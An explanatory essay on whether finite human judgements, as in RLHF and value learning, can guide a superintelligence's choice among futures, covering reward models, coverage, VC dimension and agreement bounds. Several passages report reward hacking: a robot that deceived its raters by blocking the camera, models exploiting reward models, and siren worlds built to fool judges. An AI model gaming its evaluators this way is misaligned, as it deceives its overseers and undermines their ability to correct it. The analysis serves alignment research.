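# Whether a finite number of human judgements can cover the futures a superintelligence could create

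## Asking people about possible futures, and the argument that finite questions cannot suffice

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquires its goals from human judgements instead of from a definition that a programmer writes down. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that a user can define a reward for winning at Go but would struggle to define one for driving a car. Defining one for the future of the whole world is far harder. Nobody can draw up "a list of all possible worlds and assign each of them a value", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014), so a designer needs a function that computes a value for whichever world comes up. Value learning produces that function by asking people about a sample of cases and using a learning algorithm to extend their answers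 to the rest.

People disagree about whether any sample of human judgements could be enough to guide a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could presumably bring about futures that nobody has thought of, let alone judged. According to one argument, whose main parts date from the 2010s, a finite number of judgements must therefore fail to guide it. There are too many futures to ask about, and a powerful search for the best-scoring one will end on something strange that scores well but that nobody has looked at. Critics reject different parts of this argument.

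### From answers to a value model

A *future*, or *option*, is a course for the world that an AI system could bring about and that someone could describe to a person. Its *true value* is how good it is by the standard the system ought to serve, whether or not anyone has judged it. People disagree about that standard, but the argument assumes for simplicity that there is one.

The best-known working version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. People judge replies to users, which are much smaller things than futures, but the method works the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys it from a statistician's point of view. A language model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Each such choice answers a *query*, which is one question to a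 person about one or more options, answered with a rating, a comparison or a choice. The *query budget* is the total number of answers that people can give, which is limited by money and time.

An algorithm then fits a *value model* to the answers. This is a function that assigns a score to every option, including the ones nobody has judged; machine-learning researchers call it a reward model. For comparisons the usual starting point is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person prefers A is

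P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95. The algorithm searches for the scores that make people's actual answers most probable. It works from features, so it can also score replies that no one has compared. The language model turns each reply into a long list of numbers (8,192 of them in LLaMA 70B, a model from Meta), and in the simplest version, fitting means finding a weight for each number. The same weights then apply to the numbers for a new reply.

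The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions. Comparisons can therefore show that one option is better than another, but not that either is good, unless one of them is a baseline whose value people already know.

The last step is the *search*, in which a system generates options and selects one by its score. In RLHF, the search is further training that makes high-scoring replies more likely. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model trained this way may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour departs from what it was before this training. A more capable planner might search more literally, by predicting the outcomes of many plans and carrying out the one whose outcome scores highest.

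ReQueST, a method built by Reddy and colleagues, is closer to asking about futures. The system first explores an environment at random and learns a model of how it behaves. It uses this model to compose hypothetical sequences of events, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, the system composes new hypotheticals, and the cycle repeats. A planner acts on the predicted rewards only after the predictions settle. In a simple navigation task, the fitted model identified every unsafe state and the planner never entered one, whereas the comparison methods identified none and failed 75 per cent of the time. These results are good, but they come from a small environment with simulated users who could label whatever the system showed them.

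The team also tested its planner from starting points that differed from those in training. This is a mild case of *distribution shift*, in which a model has to work on cases from a different distribution than the ones used to fit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work supplies much of the argument, explains the problem in *context disaster* with two barrels. Random draws from the first barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel but not about draws from the second, although they may still be informative if the two barrels are alike. With value models, the search itself causes a further shift. Even if people rated a random sample of options, the option with the highest score is not a random draw.

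### A running example

Suppose a complete description of a future is a list of 300 yes/no features. One feature might record whether everyone has enough to eat, another whether people can change their rulers, and another whether any people exist. Each feature doubles the number of possible lists, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. People can give at most one million ratings, each of a single list. An algorithm fits a value model to the ratings, and a search returns the list with the highest score.

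A million ratings would cover every possible future described by 19 yes-or-no features, but not quite every one described by 20. With 300 features, a million ratings would cover about one future in every 2 × 10⁸⁴.

The example understates the method's difficulty in some respects. A real future has far more than 300 features that matter, a person could hardly take one in at a glance, and nobody knows in advance which features belong on the list. The example also leaves out how the features combine into a value, which the number of futures alone does not determine.

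### The argument

In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. The space of possible futures is vastly larger than any query budget.
2. People's answers about the futures they have judged do not settle the value of all the futures they have not judged.
3. A strong optimiser, meaning a search that ranges over a great many options and returns one at or near the top, selects options with extreme scores.
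4. Some of the options with extreme scores are futures that nobody has judged and that are in truth bad.

Therefore a strong optimiser that relies on a value model of this kind will select a bad future that nobody judged.

The first premise follows by arithmetic if one accepts the description of the space. Bostrom made the same point in his remark about listing all possible worlds, but he concluded only that a designer needs a function instead of a list. A value model is such a function, so a stronger conclusion requires the second premise.

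Reddy and colleagues illustrate that premise with the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a train so that it harms one person instead of several. In their example, a user has only labelled common situations, where one of the tracks is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. Someone who counts harms and someone who believes one must not actively redirect harm onto a person would label all of these the same way. They would disagree only in the rare case where the train is heading for the larger group and the other track is also occupied. So a set of answers can be large, consistent and honest and still leave open what the person values. Reddy and colleagues, however, use the example to argue for better questions, since a single query about the rare case would distinguish the two value systems. The example shows that some sets of answers leave gaps that matter,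 but the second premise has to hold for every set that people could feasibly collect.

The main source for the third premise is Yudkowsky (2016), who proposes in *Edge instantiation* that the top-scoring solution to many problems tends to lie at a "weird extreme" of the solution space, far from the examples the designers had in mind.

Small-scale examples of the fourth premise already exist. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It instead learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the people giving feedback. The same paper cites language models that produced text that got very high scores from the reward model but low ratings from people. The second case fits the premise better because the score differed from what people would have said if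 asked, whereas in the first case people judged the behaviour themselves and were wrong.

There is also a statistical reason to expect such cases. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) traces one kind of failure to options that appear only rarely in the preference data. If people have compared a poor reply just once or twice, the recorded answer may well favour it by chance, and training may then give it a high weight. Researchers call such failures reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined the term as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They also proved that, across all possible randomised policies (rules for choosing actions), a stand-in can be safe from this only if it or the true reward is constant, and so scores every policy the same.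 When the set of policies is finite, however, there are always safe pairs in which neither reward is constant.

As worded, the four premises do not quite imply the conclusion. Some of the extreme scorers may be very good, and a search that returns one of those does no harm. The conclusion follows only if the bad ones score highest, or are at least common enough among the top scorers that the search will probably return one. Yudkowsky expects this because selecting for a high score also selects for places where the score exceeds the true value, an effect he calls Goodhart's Curse. The strength of that effect depends on how the errors are distributed and on the search, and the premises don't specify either.

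### Where the argument comes from

The numbered argument is a reconstruction and may not appear in full in any single text. Yudkowsky was writing about goals that designers "formalize or teach" by any means, not specifically about limits on the number of questions. He states two assumptions, that high intelligence does not by itself bring good goals (the orthogonality thesis) and that human values are complex. If a value were simple, designers could specify it in full, and its extreme would be exactly what people wanted. He also claims less than the conclusion above, because he says the problem is real and has no easy fix but does not call it unsolvable. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, added that an unrestricted search through possible worlds would find "siren worlds", which appeal to whoever inspects them but hide something terrible.

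Learning theorists have since reached related conclusions by other routes. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models people and AI systems as agents who exchange messages until they roughly agree on a set of objectives. If two agents differ only over something very rare, they need more samples the rarer it is, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of possible states. Nayebi concludes that with large state spaces and finite samples reward hacking is "globally inevitable". The exponential bound is a worst case for one family of procedures, built around such a rare difference, so it shows that hard cases exist but not how common they are. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the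 ones their employer can measure. It concerns evaluations that have fewer dimensions than the true objective, which is a different problem from having too few judged examples. In the running example, it would correspond to a value model that leaves out some of the 300 features altogether.

### Which premise each reply denies

Three replies recur, and they are largely independent of one another.

Some critics deny the second premise, holding that human values generalise smoothly. If similar futures have similar value, a rating of one future provides a good deal of information about others like it, and a million ratings might settle far more than a million cases. The computer scientist Ernest Davis took a similar position early on, in his response to Bostrom, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length. Davis thought that learning ethics as people now understand it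 was "one of the easier problems facing AI", and that a system that understood human morality could be made to follow it without much further difficulty.

Another reply is that only reachable futures matter. Most of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ lists in the example may describe worlds that no system could produce from the present state with the actions available to it. This reply challenges the relevance of the first premise, since the budget would have to be compared with the number of reachable futures, whatever that is.

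One can also grant both of those premises and argue that judgements need only cover what a given search will select. This allows two replies. One disputes the third premise by building a weaker search that considers a modest number of ordinary options and never reaches the extremes. The other disputes the fourth by using the available questions on the extremes themselves. ReQueST already does a little of this, since some of its hypotheticals are the behaviours with the highest predicted reward, which the user sees and can mark down before the planner acts. Nayebi talks of inevitability but reaches a similar position, recommending that oversight concentrate on the parts of the state space where safety is at stake instead of trying to cover all of it evenly.

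## What it means for queries to cover a space of futures

Everyone in this dispute agrees that people can judge only some futures. They disagree about whether those judgements could cover the rest, and "cover" can mean several things.

Let X be the set of possible futures and Q the set of futures that people have judged. Let v(x) be the true value of a future x, and v̂(x) the score the value model gives it. The search returns one future, x̂. Suppose for now that people judge correctly, so that v̂ agrees with v on everything in Q.

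### Four senses of coverage

*Exhaustive coverage* means that people have judged every future, so Q = X and there are no judgements left for the value model to predict. In the running example, this would take 2³⁰⁰ ratings.

*Metric coverage* requires a distance d(x, y) between futures. It holds when every future in X lies within r of some future in Q. In the running example, the distance could be the number of features on which two lists differ. Coverage with r = 10 would then mean that every possible future matches some judged future on at least 290 of the 300 features.

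We can't infer anything about value from that without an assumption about v. The usual assumption is that v is smooth, meaning that |v(x) − v(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y) for some fixed L. A value model that gives each future the value of its nearest judged neighbour is then never wrong by more than L × r. If value runs from 0 to 100, r is 10, and changing one feature never moves the value by more than a point, the error is at most 10. But one of the features records whether any people exist, and changing it might take the value from 90 to 0. L would then have to be at least 90, which makes the error bound at least 900 and therefore useless on a 100-point scale. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) points out that with no assumption about the function at all, an optimiser would have to try every possible input, which is exhaustive coverage again.

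*Average coverage* means that the value model is accurate on average over some fixed distribution D of futures:

E[ |v̂(x) − v(x)| ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a squared-error version for language models, where D is the distribution of the model's replies to a request before any selection. Developers check something similar when they test a reward model on comparisons they didn't use to fit it.

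*Coverage at the selected option* holds when x̂ is as good as required, however wrong v̂ may be about everything else. Liu and colleagues argue that once a reward model becomes a target, it should be judged by how far the true utility of the optimiser's choice falls short of that of the best response. A small average error doesn't guarantee that this shortfall is small.

Some papers use "coverage" differently. Huang and colleagues use it for a coefficient that compares how often two policies produce the same replies. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* uses it for the share of quality dimensions that an evaluation measures. That share can shrink quickly as an AI system gains tools, because interactions between tools add dimensions. If each tool and each pair of tools adds at least one, ten tools add at least 55 dimensions and a hundred add at least 5,050.

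### Acceptable, or nearly the best

"As good as required" can mean two things. On the *safety version*, the selected future x̂ must reach some threshold of acceptability t, so v(x̂) ≥ t. On the *best-option version*, its value must be within ε of the value of the best available future x\*, so v(x̂) ≥ v(x\*) − ε. The shortfall v(x\*) − v(x̂) is the *regret*.

Neither version implies the other. Suppose a future must be worth at least 60 out of 100 to be acceptable, and the best available future is worth 95. A system that picks a future worth 70 is safe but falls 25 points short of the best. If the best available future is worth only 50, a system can satisfy the best-option version perfectly by picking that future and still bring about something unacceptable. The best-option version guarantees safety only when the best future is at least ε above the threshold.

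The two versions also call for different questions, since comparisons need a baseline of known value for the safety version but not for the best-option version. A similar split appears in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly tries options with uncertain payoffs. In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017), Kano, Honda and colleagues study an agent that reports an option as soon as it is confident that the option's average payoff reaches a threshold. They find that efficient methods for this look quite different from efficient methods for finding the best option. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) describes a stricter task, sorting every option into those above the threshold and those below. The safety version needs only one acceptable future, provided the system picks it.

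*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to formalizing the whole argument, using a safety threshold. It counts performance as catastrophic when it falls below a level that a system could reach while knowing nothing about its environment or what people want. Its example of such a system is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A catastrophe is therefore worse than having no competent AI system at all, and a system can avoid one without coming close to the best outcome. However, the threshold applies to expected value, so a system could stay above it while running a small risk of a dreadful outcome.

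### Which senses imply which

If coverage is exhaustive, so that v̂ equals v everywhere, the average error is zero and the top-scoring future is the best one, though it is acceptable only if some future is acceptable.

Metric coverage of a smooth v is nearly as good. No error exceeds L × r, so the average error cannot exceed it either, whatever the distribution. The regret from the selected option can be up to 2 × L × r, because the value model may overrate x̂ by L × r and underrate the best future by the same amount. A search that returns the best *judged* future has a regret of at most L × r, by an argument that appears as a short lemma in *A Simple Yet Effective Approach to Robust Optimization Over Time* (2019). The best future has a judged neighbour within distance r that is worth at most L × r less, and the best judged future is worth at least as much as that neighbour.

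Average coverage doesn't ensure that the value model scores the selected option accurately. Suppose there are one billion options, with values from 0 to 1, and D makes them all equally likely. The value model scores every option correctly except one, which is worth 0 and gets a score of 1. No other option scores as high. The average error is one billionth, which is tiny by ordinary standards, but a search for the highest score always picks the bad option. Testing wouldn't help much, since a random sample of a million options would miss the bad one 99.9 per cent of the time.

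A false score can do harm even if it is only slightly higher than the best option's score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the harmful case as one where a low-value output scores above the output that is truly best. In the example, if the best option is worth 0.95, a score of 0.951 for the worthless one is enough.

The example depends on a search that examines every option. Average coverage gives some protection against a weaker search. If the search draws 1,000 options at random and returns the one with the highest score, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the bad one. Huang and colleagues prove that for searches of this kind the worst-case regret can grow roughly as √N times the root-mean-square error, where N is the number of draws. That error is about 0.00003 here, so the formula gives 0.001 for 1,000 draws. For a billion draws it gives 1, the full width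 of the scale, so average coverage gives very little protection against an exhaustive search.

The converse is also false, because the search can return an acceptable future even when the value model is wrong about almost everything. This happens if the model gives a score of 1 to a single future that people have judged acceptable and 0 to all the others.

### Choosing only among judged futures

That last value model suggests a trivial solution, in which people judge some futures and the system may choose only from those they judged acceptable. If the judgements are right and the system can bring about the future it chooses, this achieves the safety version with a finite number of queries, possibly only one. It works however large X is and whatever values v takes for other futures.

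Choosing only among futures that people have judged means losing every better future that nobody thought to ask about. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides a way to estimate this loss. In its model, the value of each option is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so answers about some options give no information about the rest. The expected value of an option that nobody has judged is therefore the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M options. If all options are available, no way of using the answers can raise the expected value of the choice more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)) above the average.

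If values in the running example behaved like this, the best of a million rated futures would be about 5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of all 2³⁰⁰ about 20 above. Reaching even 10 would take roughly 10²³ ratings. Under the same assumption, choosing only from the list has no disadvantage, because no other use of the same answers would find a better future. The restriction becomes a disadvantage when values are related, because a value model could then help find promising futures that aren't on the list. Its predictions about those futures could also be wrong, and the list was meant to remove that risk.

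The values of real options are presumably related, but the slow growth may persist even so. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to make up to 300,000 comparisons of replies, then fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to the results. The improvement in the selected replies closely followed the square root of log M, even though the fitted models can score replies outside those comparisons. Nobody knows whether whole futures would behave like replies to chatbot users.

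A future on the list is also useless if the system cannot bring it about when the time comes. Marklund and colleagues first consider a simple case in which each outcome is attainable with the same probability p, independently of the others. A system would then have to go through 1/p safe outcomes, on average, to find one it could attain. If p is one in a thousand, a list of 1,000 acceptable futures has a 37 per cent chance of containing none that the system can attain, and a list of 5,000 has a chance of a little under 1 per cent. In a more realistic case, an outcome is the full record of everything a coding agent will observe, which might take terabytes to write down. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a sufficient list might then need millions or billions of entries.

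An obvious fix is to add a rule that the system does nothing when no future on the list is attainable. In another of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and if it does nothing, the utility company still has the grid it had before. Inaction has to be a separate rule because it is a way of behaving, not a particular future that could go on the list. But a system with this rule would no longer simply maximise a score over outcomes, and their theorems concern systems that do. It might also do nothing most of the time.

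Finally, all of this assumes the judgements were right. The people who trained the simulated robot to grasp a ball would have put its camera trick on the list. They would also put one of Armstrong's siren worlds on it, because such worlds are designed to look good to the people judging them.

### What the argument has to deny

Taken literally, the claim that no finite number of judgements can suffice is false. A single correct judgement can be enough for the safety version if the system can bring about the future judged. Even exhaustive coverage takes only a finite number of judgements if the space is finite. On the usual understanding of physics, a region of limited size and energy meets this condition because it has only finitely many distinguishable states. But at a billion ratings a second, rating all 2³⁰⁰ futures in the running example would take about 6 × 10⁷³ years. The useful question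 is whether people could feasibly make enough judgements. Marklund and colleagues likewise claim that a safe objective would require a prohibitive amount of information.

The argument concludes that the system will select a bad future, which means that the safety version of coverage fails at the selected option. Its first premise rules out only exhaustive coverage, so the remaining premises have to show that the safety version fails too. It would be much easier to show that a feasible query budget fails to achieve the best-option version, but that conclusion is much less alarming, because falling short of the best future is a lost opportunity and not a disaster. Still, few people would build a superintelligence to choose from a list they had already written. Marklund and colleagues note that its promise lies in doing things that people don't know how to do. A useful reply to the argument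 therefore has to secure safety while leaving the system free to choose at least some futures that nobody has judged.

The reply that human values generalise smoothly relies on metric coverage. If it is right about L, and if a feasible number of judgements can bring r low enough, both versions follow for any search, however powerful. The reply about reachable futures uses the same senses of coverage but replaces X with a smaller set, over which exhaustive or metric coverage might be feasible. The reply about a given search directly concerns the selected option. With a weaker search, average coverage may be useful. Questions about the extremes instead extend the list during the search, so safety depends on people seeing the winning candidate before the system acts on it.

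## The number of possible futures, and when it determines how many queries are needed

The first premise of the argument is that possible futures vastly outnumber the judgements people can make. This is true by any reasonable count. It doesn't follow that people need a vast number of judgements, because one judgement can reveal a lot or very little about the value of other futures.

### How many futures there are

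The running example has only 2³⁰⁰ futures. A full physical description would allow far more, but still finitely many. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011), an essay on cosmology, cites an estimate of about e^(10¹²²) distinct states for the observable universe. A future is a whole course of events rather than a state at one moment, but Garriga and Vilenkin argue in *Many worlds in one* that such a region also has finitely many possible histories from the early universe to the present.

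In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd expresses the size of such a space in bits. A system's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can be in, so the running example needs 300 bits. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity raises the estimate to 10¹²⁰ bits, although he warns that an accurate figure will require a full quantum theory of gravity.

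Lloyd also derives a limit on computation. A system needs a minimum time to change from one distinct state to another, and this minimum is shorter for systems with more energy. He uses the energy in the observable universe to calculate that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. If each operation had rated a different future, the ratings could have covered every combination of at most about 400 yes/no features.

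These figures rule out judging every possible future separately if each is described in anything like full detail. But they count many differences that nobody cares about. Two futures that differ only in the position of a speck of dust are distinct physical states, though one judgement would presumably cover both.

### Covering a space when value is smooth

Metric coverage makes this idea precise, and we can calculate how many judgements it takes for a smooth value function. Suppose d features describe a future and each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the space of futures is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Let the distance between two futures be the largest difference between them on any single feature. Suppose also that L = 1, so the values of two futures never differ by more than the distance between them, and that the value model must be right to within 0.1 everywhere.

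One judgement then settles the value of every future within 0.1 of the judged future on all features, which is a small cube with sides of length 0.2. Five small cubes fit along each side of the large one, so filling it takes 5ᵈ of them. That is 9.8 million judgements for 10 features and about 10¹⁴ for 20. One million judgements are enough for eight features but not for nine.

No method can guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with fewer judgements. Suppose people give a value of 0.5 to every future they judge, and some other future x is more than 0.1 away from all of these. The value of x could be above 0.6 or below 0.4, since both are consistent with L = 1 and with all the answers. Whatever score the model gives x, it will be wrong by more than 0.1 in at least one of these cases. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is 0.5.

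The number of judgements needed is very sensitive to L. If L is 0.4, each judgement covers a cube with sides of 0.5, and the total falls to 2ᵈ, or about a million for 20 features. If L is 0.2, a single judgement at the centre is enough, but only because value then varies by at most 0.2 across the whole space.

If value is smooth, the number of judgements needed does not depend on the number of physical states, but it still grows exponentially with the number of features that matter. Smoothness therefore keeps the number manageable only if L is small, few features matter, or value has some further structure. Whether human values meet any of these conditions is an empirical question, which counting possible futures cannot answer.

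### Counting value functions instead of futures

The number of judgements needed depends on how many value functions are possible to begin with and how quickly people's answers eliminate them, not only on the number of futures. If value rises in a straight line with a single quantity, two exact ratings determine the value of infinitely many futures. But if 20 futures have unrelated values, people have to rate all 20. Learning theorists call the set of functions that a learner treats as possible its *hypothesis class*.

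Suppose a designer has a list of 1,024 value functions, knows that one of them is correct, and has to find out which. Each function classifies every future as acceptable or unacceptable. The designer looks for a future that exactly half of the functions classify as acceptable, and asks people whether it is. Whatever they answer, 512 candidates remain. A second such question leaves 256, and ten questions leave one. In general, if each question halves the list, the number of questions needed is log₂ of the number of candidates, however many futures there are.

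A set of k yes/no answers can form at most 2ᵏ different patterns, so no method can use them to tell more than 2ᵏ candidates apart. For a million answers, the limit is 2 to the power 1,000,000, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ futures in the running example. But if any classification of those futures might be correct, there are 2 to the power 2³⁰⁰ candidates, and people have to answer 2³⁰⁰ questions.

Halving also requires questions that split the candidates evenly, and these may not exist. Suppose people know that exactly one of the 2³⁰⁰ futures is unacceptable, but not which one. If they could say whether the bad future is in any given group, such as the futures where everyone has enough to eat, 300 answers would be enough to find it. If they can only judge one future at a time, each "acceptable" judgement eliminates just one candidate, and finding the bad future could take almost 2³⁰⁰ questions.

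One version of halving doesn't need good questions. The learner predicts each answer by a majority vote of the remaining candidates, so every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most log₂ of the number of candidates. If one future among 2³⁰⁰ is bad, the learner predicts "acceptable" every time and makes only one mistake, but that mistake is accepting the bad future.

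Most natural hypothesis classes are infinite, since the weight people put on a feature could be any number. Learning theorists often measure such classes by their *VC dimension*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. For yes/no functions, this is the size of the largest set of futures on which the class allows every possible pattern of answers. Suppose a future is acceptable whenever average income exceeds an unknown cut-off. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, but the VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off accepts the poorer of two futures and rejects the richer. If acceptability instead depends on whether a weighted sum of the 300 features exceeds a cut-off, the VC dimension is 301. If the class allows every pattern of answers across all the futures, the VC dimension is 2³⁰⁰.

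Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of random examples a learner needs is the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error rate. For a dimension of 301 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives about 30,000 examples. That many examples secure only average coverage, which is much weaker than identifying the correct function.

### Features that add up and features that interact

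In some classes, people can identify the function exactly. Suppose that value in the running example is additive, so that changing one feature of the present world adds or subtracts a fixed number of points whatever else changes. The function then has 301 unknowns, which are the value of the present world and the effect of each change. People can rate the present world and the 300 futures that differ from it in one feature. If the ratings are exact, subtracting the present world's rating from each of the others gives all the effects. The value model is then right about all 2³⁰⁰ futures, including extreme ones that nobody has looked at.

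Value is unlikely to be additive. For instance, whether people can change their rulers makes no difference if no people exist. An interaction of this kind between two features requires a separate number for the pair, and people can find it by rating the future in which both features change. There are 44,850 pairs of features, so a function with all pairwise interactions takes 45,151 ratings. The count goes up steeply as larger groups of features interact:

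| Largest group of features that can interact | Exact ratings needed |
|---|---|
| One (additive) | 301 |
| Two | 45,151 |
| Three | about 4.5 million |
| Four | about 335 million |
| All 300 (any function at all) | 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A million ratings are therefore more than enough for all the pairs but too few for all the triples. Each count equals the number of unknowns, so fewer ratings are not enough unless we know something else about the function.

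Most of the interactions might be zero. Suppose only 100 of the 45,151 numbers in the pairwise case are nonzero. Specifying which ones takes about 1,020 bits, and people then only have to find 100 values. Statistical methods can recover sparse functions like this from suitably varied questions, and here they might need a few thousand ratings instead of 45,151.

Real ratings also contain errors, so the choice of questions matters. In the additive scheme above, the rating of the present world is used to calculate every effect. If it is wrong by one point, the prediction for a future with all 300 changes will be wrong by 299. It is better to ask about futures that each combine roughly half of the changes, in a balanced pattern. Independent errors then largely cancel, and the prediction for any given future is about as accurate as a single rating.

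The argument's second premise was that people's answers don't determine the value of the futures they haven't judged. This is true if any value function is possible, but false if the function is additive or has only pairwise interactions. The number of futures is the same in all three cases.

### Learning enough to choose well

A system that only has to pick one good option may not need to learn the whole value function. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, work out when a system can learn to pick a good option. In their setting, a language model, the *reference policy*, produces several candidate replies to a request, and the system must pick a good one. It learns from earlier requests for which people have labelled every candidate as good or bad.

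The three main assumptions are that rewards are binary, so a reply is either good or bad; that the true reward function belongs to the hypothesis class; and that for practically every request, the reference policy produces a good reply with at least some fixed probability. The class is *alignment learnable* if, for any desired error rate and confidence level, some finite number of labelled requests and some finite number of candidate replies per request are enough. The same numbers must work for every function in the class, every distribution of requests and every reference policy that meets the third assumption.

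Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of functions is alignment learnable if and only if a quantity they call its *alignment dimension* is finite. The definition uses sets of d cases, each made up of a request and a pair of replies. A set passes the test if, for every way of choosing one reply from each pair, the class contains a function under which the chosen replies are good and the others are bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some set of d cases passes, and it is infinite if there is no largest d.

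One of the paper's examples shows how far the alignment dimension can be from the VC dimension. Every request has two possible replies. The first is always good, and the second is good for some requests and bad for others, with no pattern. The VC dimension is infinite, because no number of labels on other requests reveals whether the second reply to a new request is good. But the alignment dimension is zero, and the system needs no labels, provided it draws enough candidates for at least one to be good. It picks the first reply if that is among the candidates. Otherwise it picks the second, which must be good because it is the only candidate.

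The general method learns to compare replies in pairs and then runs a tournament among the candidates. If every comparison between a good reply and a bad one is correct, each good reply beats all the bad ones, so the reply with the most wins must be good. Fitting a value model first and then optimising its score can fail even where the tournament succeeds. In another example with an alignment dimension of zero, Hanneke and colleagues show that this approach fails for any fitted function that can only label replies as good or bad. They leave open whether a function with graded scores, which value models normally have, would do better.

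The theorem doesn't show whether the number of labels needed is feasible. The alignment dimension is finite on any finite space, so even an arbitrary classification of the running example's futures is learnable in the theorem's sense. Its alignment dimension is 2²⁹⁹, because the 2³⁰⁰ futures form 2²⁹⁹ separate pairs. A second result gives a better idea of how many labels are needed. If the system gets m labelled requests with k candidates each, and the dimension is at least 4mk², there are cases in which it has at least a two-in-seven chance of an error rate of one in eight or more. With 50 candidates per request, avoiding such cases for an arbitrary classification could take about 10⁸⁶ labelled requests. By contrast, if acceptability depends on a weighted sum of the 300 features, the alignment dimension is at most 300.

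In both cases the guarantee applies only when the system chooses among a limited number of candidates from the same reference policy that supplied the training examples. The guarantee would therefore not cover a superintelligence that searches all possible futures for the best one.

### Agreement with and without a shared prior

A designer can give each value function a probability before asking any questions, instead of ruling it in or out. These probabilities form a *prior*. Two results about agreement suggest that a prior can greatly affect how much people and an AI system need to communicate.

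The more optimistic result comes from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*. Two perfectly rational agents have the same prior over possible states of the world but have since learned different things. They want to agree about some quantity between 0 and 1, such as how good a proposed action would be. They take turns announcing their estimates, and each updates on the other's announcements. Aaronson proves that they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, whether there are ten possible states or 2³⁰⁰.

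The proof tracks the average squared estimate under the shared prior. As the agents learn more, their estimates spread out from the initial average towards 0 and 1, which raises the average square. As long as the agents have at least a δ chance of disagreeing by more than ε, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so the process must end within 1/(δε²) messages. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this kind to several quantities at once, and these bounds also don't depend on how complicated the prior is.

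Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior. For two agents and one objective, his bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. The D term covers the messages the agents use to reach a common prior, after which they can follow a version of Aaronson's procedure. If each list in the running example is a state, D is 2³⁰⁰. The bound depends on D rather than on the 300 bits needed to identify the actual list because a prior over the lists consists of almost 2³⁰⁰ separate probabilities, and the agents could differ on any of them.

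Nayebi's bound is an upper limit, so agents with different priors may not always need this many messages. His proof that the dependence on D is unavoidable covers only procedures in which the agents construct a common prior from a certain set of equations and no single bit of a message can change their beliefs very abruptly. His lower bound for all procedures doesn't grow with D, so there could be a much faster method that nobody has found.

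Aaronson's result guarantees only that the agents will probably agree according to their shared prior, so they may still disagree in states that both wrongly consider very unlikely. They also only have to agree with each other, so if Alice and Bob both start out almost certain that some kind of future is harmless, they can agree about it within a few messages and both be wrong. Aaronson conjectures that in some cases, agreeing in every possible state would take a number of bits proportional to the length of the agents' information. In the running example, that would still be hundreds of bits rather than 2³⁰⁰.

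The number of futures matters a great deal if people and an AI system have unrelated priors and have to reconcile them state by state, but it may hardly matter if they share a prior. A system can get the information in its prior from sources other than these queries. Developers train language models on trillions of words of text, much of it about what people want, before anyone rates a reply. Someone who thinks a feasible number of queries is enough can argue that this training gives a system a good prior over human values. An opponent can grant that and still doubt that the prior is good for futures unlike anything people have written about. The two could accept every number in this dispute and still disagree about the prior and the hypothesis class.

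### When the true value function is not in the class

Most of the small numbers above depend on the hypothesis class containing the true value function. Suppose designers assume that only pairs of features interact, and people give exact ratings to all 45,151 futures with at most two changes. Suppose also that three particular changes are disastrous together, although any two of them are harmless. A pairwise function fits all the ratings perfectly, so the designers couldn't detect the error from the ratings. But the value model is wrong about every future that contains all three changes, which is one future in eight.

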